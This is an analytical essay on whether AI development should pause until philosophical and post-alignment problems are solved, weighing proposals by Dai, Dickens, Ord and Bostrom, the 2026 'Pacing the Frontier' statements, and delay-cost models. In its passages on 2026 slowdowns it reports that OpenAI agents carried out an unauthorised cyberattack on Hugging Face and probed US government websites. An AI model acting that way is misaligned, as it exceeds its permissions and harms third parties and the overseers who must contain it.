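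A legible problem is a safety problem that decision-makers understand well enough to withhold deployment until someone solves it. They tend to overlook illegible problems. Dai argues that solving legible problems can make the world less safe, because decision-makers then see no reason to delay deployment even though illegible problems remain.

Suppose a company will release a powerful AI once researchers have stopped it from deceiving its users, which will take six years. The company has overlooked a philosophical problem that would take ten years to solve, so it will release the AI four years too early. If additional researchers solve deception in four years, the company will release it six years too early. But if somebody convinces the company that the philosophical problem is serious, it will wait ten years.

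The example works only if the company is willing to wait. If it would release the AI after six years whether or not the AI was deceptive, solving deception in four years would make the release safer, and making the philosophical problem legible would not delay it. Thornley expects something closer to this, and sees explaining the problems mainly as a way to get people to use future AI on them. Explaining the problems is useful on either view, but solving legible problems does harm only if Dai is right about how decision-makers behave.

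Dai, who made his name in cryptography, has suggested telling AI developers to treat their own ideas about ethics the way cryptographers treat new ciphers. Cryptographers warn people not to "roll their own crypto", meaning that nobody should rely on a cipher they invented until experts have reviewed it extensively and agreed that it is probably secure. The comparison explains the danger well, but philosophers rarely reach that kind of agreement. Anyone who followed the rule strictly could never deploy an AI that depends on a disputed moral view, which makes schemes that avoid such views more valuable.

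### Ten years

Dickens thinks direct research on post-alignment problems will fail if transformative AI arrives within the next decade. These are the serious problems that remain even if AI systems do what they are told, such as moral error and the treatment of digital minds. He argues that researchers can't tell how much progress they are making on them or how much work remains. Some similar philosophical problems have seen very little progress in 300 years, so he expects no meaningful progress in the next ten. A mistake about any one of these problems could also be catastrophic, yet most research addresses only one. He therefore wants people to look for measures that would help with all of them, and he considers a pause in AI development the best of these.

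He also warns that finding the right answer doesn't make people act on it. His example is factory farming, which continues even though, he says, nearly all moral philosophers condemn it. The 2020 survey didn't ask about factory farming, but 48 percent of philosophers thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products in ordinary circumstances, so philosophers may agree less than he suggests about what people should do. That would make the problem he describes worse, because philosophers may have no shared advice to give.

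The evidence on convergence supports his forecast. If the profession's opinions move by a few points in a decade, a funder can't expect it to settle consciousness and population ethics by the mid-2030s. His argument is weaker against research that can help without settling such questions. A set of carefully rated arguments is useful even when half finished, and an impossibility theorem can stop a company from claiming that its moral theory has no drawbacks. A complete theory of philosophical reasoning, however, may be of little use until it is finished. A funder who shares Dickens's deadline should therefore spend most of the money on tests, on alignment schemes that work under many moral views, and on explaining the problems to people who can delay a deployment. The funder should leave metaphilosophy to the few researchers who have a promising idea.

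## What kind of slowdown the argument supports

A pause in AI development could last two weeks, while engineers repair a security flaw, or several thousand years, while humanity works out what it should value. People who worry about philosophical mistakes have proposed at least four kinds of slowdown, which differ in what would stop, when it would stop, and what would allow it to resume.

| Proposal | What stops | When | What would end it |
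|---|---|---|---|
| A pause now | Work on more capable AI | Immediately | For Dickens, knowing how to solve both alignment and the post-alignment problems |
| Human-level AI first, then a pause | Work on AI beyond human level | Before AI starts to improve itself rapidly | Firm enough philosophical ground to build superintelligence |
| The long reflection | Radical steps such as superintelligence and settling the galaxy | Before each step | Good evidence that the risk of that step is low or unavoidable |
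| Dai's Long Self-Correction | Superintelligence and other extremely powerful technologies | Before anyone builds them | Humans have corrected enough of their own flaws to justify reshaping the universe |

These proposals overlap. Ord counts superintelligence among the technologies that a long reflection would postpone, so the reflection would include a pause in AI. It would also cover decisions that have little to do with AI, such as who may settle other star systems.

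The date of a pause matters because it affects who can do the philosophy. If humans work alone, a five-year pause gives them five more years. If AI systems at about human level make philosophy twenty times faster, and developers stop there for five years, the pause yields a century's worth of philosophy at the human pace, which is Dai's minimum estimate of what humanity needs. If the systems only double the speed, the pause yields ten years' worth.

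Something like this may already have happened in technical safety research. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes someone who used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. This person now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome, because AI agents have sped up the best alignment researchers so much. Nobody has reported a similar gain in philosophy.

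### Dickens's comparison

Dickens compares four ways to make it more likely that somebody solves the post-alignment problems. People could study which research would help with all the problems at once, pause AI development, build human-level AI and then perhaps pause, or learn how to steer a superintelligent AI towards solving the problems itself.

He thinks studying research priorities soon stops being useful, because at some point people have to choose a strategy. He also thinks a superintelligence would be hard to steer, because nobody knows how to grade philosophical work during training. An AI that worked out the correct ethics would still have to act on it when people wanted something else. And if a philosophically competent AI required a very different kind of training, companies would have to be willing to adopt that training.

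Building human-level AI first would let people use it to help with the philosophy, but the AI would already have to be reasonably well aligned and refuse harmful requests however cleverly a user phrased them. Developers would then have to stop before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Dickens expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so by default the explosion would come before the philosophical answers. Anyone who favours this plan therefore has to start preparing now for a pause. The plan would work without a pause only if the philosophical problems were much easier than they look.

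A commenter on his essay defended this plan, arguing that stopping at human-level AI should reduce the danger of misalignment compared with going straight to superintelligence, because researchers would have much better evidence that they could control their systems. The commenter was also not very worried that people would align a superintelligence but fail to get good philosophy from it, at least by human standards.

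Dickens argues that the case for pausing is stronger for post-alignment problems than for alignment, because AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment. They mostly ignore the other problems, apart from what he calls a weak effort by Anthropic on a few, such as AI welfare. So a person who trusts the companies to make AI obedient has no similar reason to trust them to find out whether it can suffer.

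The case for a pause is weaker because a pause leaves the problems to people, most of whom don't care about AI welfare, the suffering of wild animals, or the possibility of AI systems torturing simulated people to gain an advantage in a conflict. Dickens thinks an aligned superintelligence might do better than humans on such problems, even if nobody directed it to work on them.

The second observation greatly weakens the case for a pause as time for research. Suppose ten people work on these problems. A five-year pause gives them 50 additional working years, and a funder could buy the same amount by hiring 50 more people for one year. The newcomers might be less productive, but hiring them is so much cheaper that a pause is justified only if it also draws many more people into the work or prevents irreversible mistakes while the research continues.

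Dickens still concludes that a pause is the best option. He doubts that it is achievable and that it would help, but he doubts the alternatives even more.

### The Long Self-Correction

In July 2026 Dai proposed the Long Self-Correction because neither "AI pause" nor "long reflection" described what he wanted. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he objects that "AI pause" doesn't specify how long to pause or for what purpose. He thinks a pause meant to make later AI systems safer overlooks the deeper problem that humans aren't safe either. In his view they can't safely build powerful AI, oversee it, or serve as the target for its values.

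A reader answered that advocates of a pause deliberately leave its purpose open, because they disagree about the long-term solution but would all need time to develop one and to choose between the candidates. Dai thought this made sense and said he didn't want to replace "AI pause" where that term fit better.

Dai doesn't think more reflection would be enough, even if aligned AI did it for people. He lists eight flaws that he wants humanity to correct. People have no moral theory without serious problems, they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and they don't realise how bad they are. They compete for status through morality, often in ways that discourage careful thought. They also want power and status, which one person can gain only at another's expense, and they seldom discuss this motive when they plan how to improve the world. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical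 systems easily mislead them. They don't understand the nature of philosophy, and they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making AI corrigible or ensuring that the right people win the race to build it.

Dai's main example of overconfidence is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was making money to do as much good as possible. One commenter thought the example showed fraud and bad incentives, not bad philosophy. Another pointed out that the collapse would never have happened if Bankman-Fried had followed the rules. Ordinary morality has clear rules about other people's money but no comparable rules about how many digital minds a person may create, so the second reply is fair about FTX but doesn't extend to digital minds.

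The same list might include traits that society needs. The commenter who saw FTX as a case of fraud also argued that status is what motivates most people to do anything, and that a culture that honoured philosophical reflection above all else might get little else done. The commenter thought the real bottleneck was poor large-scale coordination, since people must coordinate both to contain the risks and to carry out any long correction. Dai agrees that humanity coordinates badly, but he left this off his list because he wanted to focus on flaws that seem hard to fix even with help from AI or more intelligent humans.

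That restriction complicates Dai's own plan. In another discussion, someone described his first choice as an AI pause combined with the enhancement of human intelligence, and he didn't dispute it in his reply. More intelligent people might discover better moral theories and see further ahead, but they might also become better at defending whatever earns them status. In the trolley experiments, the order of the cases affected people's verdicts even when they had philosophical training, so better general reasoning may not be enough either.

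Dai relies mainly on a process he doesn't claim to understand. He writes that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on their flaws over a very long time. He wants to preserve the environment in which this happens and to prevent anyone from gaining the power to permanently derail that progress.

One reader thought technology readily explains moral progress, because it made decent behaviour easier and more rewarding. In this account, a rich person in 2026 has no use for slaves, and celebrities behave well because millions of people are watching them. The reader also thought most of the improvement was fake, since people condemn cruelty to animals and keep paying for it. If this account is even partly right, a slowdown that froze all technology could stop the moral progress that Dai hopes to protect. Stopping only the technologies that threaten irreversible change would be safer.

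Another reader proposed this limit, arguing that societies learn by trial and error and will correct themselves as long as they can survive their mistakes and the mistakes are small and slow enough. On this view, people only have to avoid steps they can't undo, which may be much easier than becoming wiser before they go on. But they may not recognise such a step when they take it. For instance, a law that gave digital minds the vote could look like an ordinary reform.

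Dai and Ord also disagree about what should come first. Ord would first deal with urgent threats to humanity's survival and then let people think. Dai believes that humanity won't be secure until the correction is mostly finished, because people might slide into values from which they never recover, or might end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord replied that such traps would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also doubts that anyone should set up a formal structure for the process, since moral progress over the past three thousand years never had one.

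### What would end the pause

One participant in the discussion of Dai's post asked how anybody would know when humans are safe. Another suggested building a mathematical model of the tension between technology and society's ability to control it, and testing the model against historical events. Humans would be safe when the model showed a stable system or one with regular cycles instead of a chaotic one. If no such model could predict anything, there would be no way to know. The first participant said they had suspected the answer would be "never", which they thought ruled the idea out.

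A model of this kind could at best measure stability, and a stable society can have terrible values, as slave societies did for centuries. Dai needs a test of whether people reason well about philosophy, but Ord told Dai he wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. Nobody can specify when humans have become good enough at philosophy without being able to explain what it means to be bad at it.

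Another commenter tried to explain by analogy how someone could reflect carefully and still be wrong. Suppose you try to factorise an enormous number. You find the factors 2 and 7, search for another hundred years by the best method you know, and find nothing more. Then someone shows you a factor you missed. Your method was reasonable, but you hadn't found the true answer. A critic replied that a number has the same factors however you look for them, whereas on some views of ethics the right answer is whatever a good process of reflection produces. The cases also differ in practice, because you can check a proposed factor with a single division, while a civilisation has no comparable way to check whether its reflection missed something.

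If a slowdown is meant to last "until we have solved metaphilosophy," people may be unable to tell when to end it. An observer of Schmidhuber's machine can't tell whether its current answer is final, and people watching philosophers would have the same problem.

They could also stop too early. Suppose humanity reviews the question every year, and in any year before it is ready there is a probability $f$ that it wrongly decides to go ahead. The chance of at least one such mistake in $N$ years is

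$$1 - (1 - f)^N.$$

If humanity had a 2 percent chance each year of wrongly ending the pause, the chance of it doing so within a century would be 87 percent. Lowering the annual chance to 0.1 percent would reduce this to about 10 percent. Keeping the risk below 5 percent for a thousand years would require an annual chance of about 1 in 20,000. A long pause therefore requires extraordinarily steady judgment from people who, according to Dai, overestimate themselves.

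Other proposals tie a slowdown to conditions that people can observe. *Coordinated Pausing* uses tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails them, its developer pauses certain research, other developers pause too, and all of them investigate. The scheme would face practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law, but everyone could see whether a model had failed.

The Future of Life Institute's public statement from October 2025 has broader conditions. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the ban would end only with broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, together with strong public support. Surveys could measure both, but both conditions could be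 met while every philosophical question that worries Dai remained open. Scientists could agree that an AI was controllable without knowing what anyone should tell it to do, and the public could support development without caring about digital minds.

Ord sets no single test for when the long reflection should end. He would postpone a radical technology until people were sure that its risk was low, found that the risk was unavoidable, or developed a safer version. They could then adopt it if they judged it worthwhile. This seems more workable than waiting until all of philosophy is solved, because some decisions require much less philosophy than others. People don't need a theory of infinite value to allow a small settlement on Mars, though they may need a good deal of ethics before they let self-copying machines occupy every reachable galaxy.

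One could also decide year by year. The earlier inequality for whether a slowdown is worthwhile applies to each additional year $t$, so people should continue as long as

$$s \cdot \Delta q_t > c_t,$$

where $\Delta q_t$ is how much that year raises the chance of right answers and $c_t$ is what it costs. Nobody has to recognise a complete solution to use this rule. It would end a pause when the remaining improvements became small, and also when people were getting nowhere. Dai could reasonably object that a field may stall for decades before a breakthrough, and Dickens doubts that researchers can tell how much progress they are making. The rule does at least prevent an open-ended pause from continuing only because its goal is still out of reach.

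### Whether the problem is too vague to justify a pause

In an exchange about whether the work is tractable, one critic accepted that some people should study metaphilosophy but wanted them to work on a much smaller problem than solving everything or finding a perfect standard of truth. The critic feared that Dai's supporters might otherwise construct a problem that has no solution and then use its unsolved state to justify very costly policies such as AI pauses, without showing why the problem is so important.

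The critic also thought that philosophy and politics together could probably secure 80 to 90 percent of the future's value, and that this would be far easier than securing all of it. Part of the reason is moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that each side considers an improvement. For example, someone who cares about wild animals could give up distant galaxies in return for the protection of animals on Earth. These bargains would limit the damage from unresolved disagreements, but they would not help beings whose interests none of the bargainers recognised.

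The critic's opponent answered that metaphilosophy belongs in a portfolio of approaches, as insurance against everyone having the wrong idea. Judging the current plans by the usual standards can't settle whether they cover everything, because those standards may be mistaken. Another reply was that narrowing the problem too early would push researchers back into the strategies they were trying to find an alternative to. The critic agreed that a portfolio was sensible.

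The portfolio argument supports funding research much better than it supports a pause. An investor can put a little money into an unlikely idea and leave the rest where it was, but a complete pause stops the whole industry. So the critic is right that those who want a pause for philosophical reasons should name the decisions they want to delay. People can examine a claim like "Nobody should give AI systems irreversible control of governments until we know more about whose interests count" much more easily than "Nobody should go on until we understand philosophy."

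The economist Robin Hanson has a different objection to the long reflection. As Ord describes it, the reflection would bring stagnation, because all new technologies and choices would stop until they were proved safe or the reflection ended. Ord calls this a straw man, because he and MacAskill wanted to delay only radical steps. In the meantime, people would develop many narrower and safer tools, and Ord mentions Wikipedia, theorem provers and the software Mathematica as models.

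A participant in the discussion of Dai's post thought advocates of a pause should describe in detail the future they have in mind. They might argue, for example, that people could keep applying the AI of 2031 until it had helped cure cancer and raised the whole world to an American middle-class standard of living. That future would not be stagnant, but whether the AI of 2031 would be capable enough to bring it about is a guess.

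Ord's reply leaves a problem of enforcement. Somebody has to decide which technologies count as radical and stop everyone else from building them, perhaps for thousands of years. An authority strong enough to do this could also impose its own values, and Dai's plan depends on nobody having the power to derail moral progress. A brief pause would need much less enforcement. The longer the philosophical work takes, the greater the risk that the slowdown itself locks in the authority's values.

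### The slowdowns of 2026

The 2026 calls for a slowdown had other motives. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not call for a stop or a pause. According to one count reproduced by thezvi, the signatories included almost 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

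The signatories say they worry that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They write that society may need time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". They do not list philosophical unreadiness as a reason, although "emerging risks" is broad enough to include it. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the phrase could equally mean today's security failures or AI replacing humanity. thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise because it let more people sign.

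*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) collects public comments from seventy signatories explaining why they signed. They mostly wrote about losing control of AI, its misuse, the race between companies or countries, and the need for oversight. The comments closest to Dai's concern are about society's readiness. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that people took longer than anyone can remember to develop laws and institutions for human intelligence, and wanted the option to spend any time at all doing the same for AI. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wrote that it takes time to understand how large groups of people will use advanced AI together. Dai would agree with both, but neither says humans reason badly about ethics.

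Two of the signatories have disagreed with Dai about philosophy. Rohin Shah questioned whether people need to start on metaphilosophy early, and Carlsmith thinks most of the philosophy can wait. They evidently don't need Dai's argument to want the option of slowing down. Their support makes a slowdown more likely, but it doesn't make people more likely to spend the time on philosophy.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went beyond asking for the option to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities, though he expected progress to still seem fast. The risks he lists are loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that two developments persuaded him: AI was getting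 better at developing more advanced AI, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating with companies in other democracies, and eventually seeking agreements with authoritarian states. Mint reports that he wants companies to spend the time they gain on better operations, alignment, testing and the study of what happens inside models. These measures could make AI systems do what people want, but they would not help people work out what they ought to want.

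Political leaders were less enthusiastic than Amodei's competitors. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would protect people from misuse but do little about lock-in, because the companies would still have the most powerful systems and fewer outsiders would know what those systems could do.

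OpenAI stopped some of its work. The day before Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned training run. Both followed the attack on Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this to agents that had probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

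These pauses were easy to justify and could be short because they had a clear purpose and a condition that engineers could hope to meet. Two weeks is enough to repair a sandbox, the sealed environment in which an AI runs, but philosophers' opinions barely moved over eleven years in the PhilPapers surveys. Each pause also covered only one company's work, so it gave the world no extra time if a competitor was close behind.

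In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily to follow them. He argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He adds, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the right choices can make the risks very small. Thezvi calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment and considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

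Dai would have a different objection, because Amodei counts on people to make good choices and Dai thinks their ability to do so is what needs repair. Suppose that in two years AI agents stay inside their sandboxes, independent evaluators confirm it, and researchers can see how a model reaches its decisions. OpenAI would have its safeguards, and Amodei would have much of what he wanted the extra time for. Development could then speed up again without anyone having to find out whether the models can suffer.

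## What delay would cost

Continuing a pause until someone found the answer would also cause losses, and their size depends on whose interests count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated them separately for everyone who could ever live and for people alive today.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives humanity loses for each second that it puts off settling other star systems. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, has about $10^{13}$ stars. Computers powered by a single star might perform $10^{42}$ operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take $10^{17}$. The supercluster could therefore support

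$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

minds at once. If each lived for a century, a century's delay would cost $10^{38}$ lives, or roughly $10^{29}$ a second. Someone who doubts that software can have a mind can count ten billion biological people around each star instead, and the loss is still more than $10^{13}$ lives a second.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom argued that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should put reducing existential risk ahead of avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of their resources. If those resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 percent of them, which is about as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing everything. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

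Bostrom defined existential risk as extinction or anything else that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. An irreversible moral error might qualify, so Dai can use the same argument. On these assumptions, a century's delay wastes one ten-millionth of the possible value, and it would be worthwhile if it improved the odds of a good future by more than that. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for the cost of never settling space or settling it badly, whereas Bostrom's subtitle refers to the cost of delay.

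The 2003 paper also considers a person-affecting view, on which we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view extinction is terrible because it cuts short actual lives, but delay also matters, because people alive today who might have lived to enjoy an advanced civilisation could die of old age first. Someone with this view therefore has to weigh safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

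### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the benefits of delaying superintelligence against the harms for people now alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics have, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

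His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's annual risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it now with a probability $x$ of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the prize. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

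People can also wait for the technology to become safer. Let $p_0$ be the risk of catastrophe today, $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it, and $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that maximises life expectancy is then

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r} \ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right),$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some results.

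| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

About 2.5 percent of the people alive in the model die each year, so waiting makes sense only while safety improves quickly enough to offset those deaths. Waiting therefore isn't worthwhile if progress is very slow, and it needn't last long if progress is very fast, because AI soon becomes safe enough to deploy.

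Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years. People may also value their first extra decades more than their last, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. This also lengthens the waits, but only modestly. The old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait under the formula is about 4 months for someone with 10 years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60.

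In his fuller model, researchers make their fastest progress on safety just after they get a system capable enough to matter, because they can then test the system itself. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to reach that point quickly and wait a few months or years before deploying the system widely.

Bostrom's model concerns a delay for technical safety. People now alive would probably gain less from a delay for philosophy, because a failure in the model kills everyone, while a civilisation with the wrong population ethics could still cure its members' diseases. Studying a finished AI system may also not speed up philosophy as it does safety research in the model, unless the system turns out to be good at philosophy. Bostrom sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including the moral status of digital minds, infinite ethics and unusual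 decision theories. These make up a large part of what Dai wants people to understand before they go ahead.

### What people alive today care about

Most critics objected to the model's ethics rather than its arithmetic. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that besides long and pleasant lives, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth knowing because it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where several theories have votes.

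A commenter called habryka found the view "deeply sociopathic" as a guide for society. He pointed out that every earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to risk humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments are closer to serving existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, and often leave later generations with debts. Another participant cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But habryka thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile and otherwise lived happily until they died. That seems right, but it doesn't follow from the model, because nobody's life gets shorter in this case.

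Even modest concern for later generations makes the wait much longer. One commenter programmed the model and asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. People willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

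A delay of a century, Dai's minimum, would sacrifice much more. In the same example, life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 150, even if the launch were perfectly safe by then, because more than 90% of the people alive today would be dead. Someone who supports such a delay has to give future people far more weight than present ones, or expect medicine to keep people alive in the meantime.

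Several critics did expect that. One complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to greatly extend life without superintelligence. This matters because he accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. If the rate of aging were going to fall by 90 percent within five years, he writes, a 50-year delay might carry no more risk of death than ten years do now. Other critics pointed to cryonics, which preserves people's bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them. Another questioned the assumption that everyone would get the 1,400 years. If only a few thousand billionaires did, average life expectancy would barely rise above 40.

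In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, which led to another objection. A commenter imagined killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. The simple model treats this as equivalent to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, but almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about later generations should think Bostrom's gamble is even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom replied that he had shown only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance. The reply is fair, but it means that his 97 percent is not a risk anybody should accept.

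In his critical essay *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

### A cost that depends on the philosophy

Suppose a good outcome has a 40 percent chance today, and a 50-year delay would make it certain. On the total view, waiting is far better than launching today, because it raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points and loses only 50 years out of a billion. In Bostrom's model of people now alive, the same delay is a mistake. Launching today gives them $0.4 \times 1400 = 560$ years of life on average, while waiting gives them about 430, because more than 70 percent of them die first. The longest wait they should accept, even for a guarantee of success, is about 38 years.

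On a critical-level view, every second of delay is a gain if the welfare of people settling other galaxies would be below the critical level. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper prioritises preventing suffering and thought that the poor state of our civilisation made launching AI less appealing, not more.

Anyone who wants to stop AI development until philosophers have settled population ethics must already take a position on it to know whether stopping is worthwhile. Waiting for a proof would not avoid this, because the impossibility theorems show that every theory has some unwelcome implication.

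One response is to look for delays that are acceptable on many moral theories. A pause of a few months or years, shortly before developers deploy a very powerful system, is a good candidate. It loses almost no value on a total utilitarian view, and in Bostrom's model it is often the best choice for people now alive. A century's pause is hard to justify on a person-affecting view. This approach therefore supports short pauses more strongly than the long ones Dai has in mind.

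For someone who dies during the wait, delaying AI is as irreversible as a failed launch. This weakens a common argument for caution, which is that people can always build AI later but can't undo having built it, though the argument still holds for humanity as a whole.

### What else happens during the wait

Of the harms from delaying AI, deaths have the most reliable figures. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million in a year and 310 million in five years. Nobody knows how many of these deaths AI would have prevented. Bostrom expects systems just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect, because new treatments need long trials and take time to reach most of the world. If AI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, each year of delay would result in about 6 million avoidable deaths, and an even larger number of people would suffer avoidable illnesses.

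Participants in the discussion also disagreed about whether to call these deaths a harm. One argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another called this a forgone benefit, since nobody can sue a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. The defender of faster progress answered that a government forcing companies to stop is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. That comparison works best if the operation would endanger only the patient. People who want a pause think the operation also endangers everyone else in the building, which gives them a reason to interrupt it.

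Another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could occur during the delay. There is only poor evidence of how likely this is each year, since civilisation has never collapsed worldwide and historical frequencies are of little use for estimating the risk from weapons that don't exist yet. Bostrom expects the danger to grow as other powerful technologies appear, and thinks that AI systems already in use could add to it. A well-aligned superintelligence might protect people from these dangers. One of his critics replied that it was blind faith to expect more advanced AI to help rather than add to the risk, because nobody knows how to align or control it.

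If only some developers stop, those who continue gain an advantage, and they may be less careful. Bostrom lists this among many ways a pause could backfire, along with secret programmes and a national security exemption that moves the work into the military. He gives no data on how likely these are. A company can pause alone only until a competitor catches up, and he puts the current lead at a few months, which is enough time to fix a security flaw but not to make much progress in philosophy.

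A lab that pauses could also fall behind by much more than the length of the pause. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that when progress is steady, a lab that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the first lab to reach that point could end up many years ahead. A careful company that stops just before then could lose its influence over everything that follows. Ord is more optimistic than many people about a broad agreement, and thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence because existing systems will make the danger visible.

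A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If developers stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they can make a large jump when the pause ends. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. After a five-year pause, the next model could use 32 times as much as the last, and society would not have had the chance to adapt to models in between. No industry-wide pause has tested this prediction. A critic of the paper answered that a real pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms. That would prevent the jump, but governments would have to control a much larger part of the economy.

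Bostrom worries that such control could push the world towards totalitarianism, or that a brief moratorium could become permanent. The same critic pointed out that governments already control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without a global dictatorship, and argued that large data centres are no harder to control today. This is good evidence that a short pause could be enforced without totalitarianism. But over many decades, better chips and algorithms could let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, and enforcement would then require monitoring nearly everyone.

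### A break-even rule

Ignoring for now the interests of people who die in the meantime, delay pays if the chance of a good outcome after it, multiplied by the chance of surviving until then, exceeds the chance without it. Let $q_0$ be the chance of a good outcome without a delay, $q_D$ the chance after a delay of $D$ years, and $h$ the annual risk that some other catastrophe ends the story first. The rule is

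$$q_D \,(1-h)^D > q_0.$$

Suppose the starting chance is 40 percent and the delay lasts 50 years. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving the wait, so the later chance has to exceed $0.40/0.95$, or about 42 percent, for the delay to improve the overall odds. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving is about 61 percent, and the later chance has to exceed 66 percent. The table gives the threshold for other delays.

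| Delay | Background risk 0.1% a year | Background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40.2% | 42% |
| 50 years | 42% | 66% |
| 100 years | 44% | Impossible |
| 1,000 years | Impossible | Impossible |

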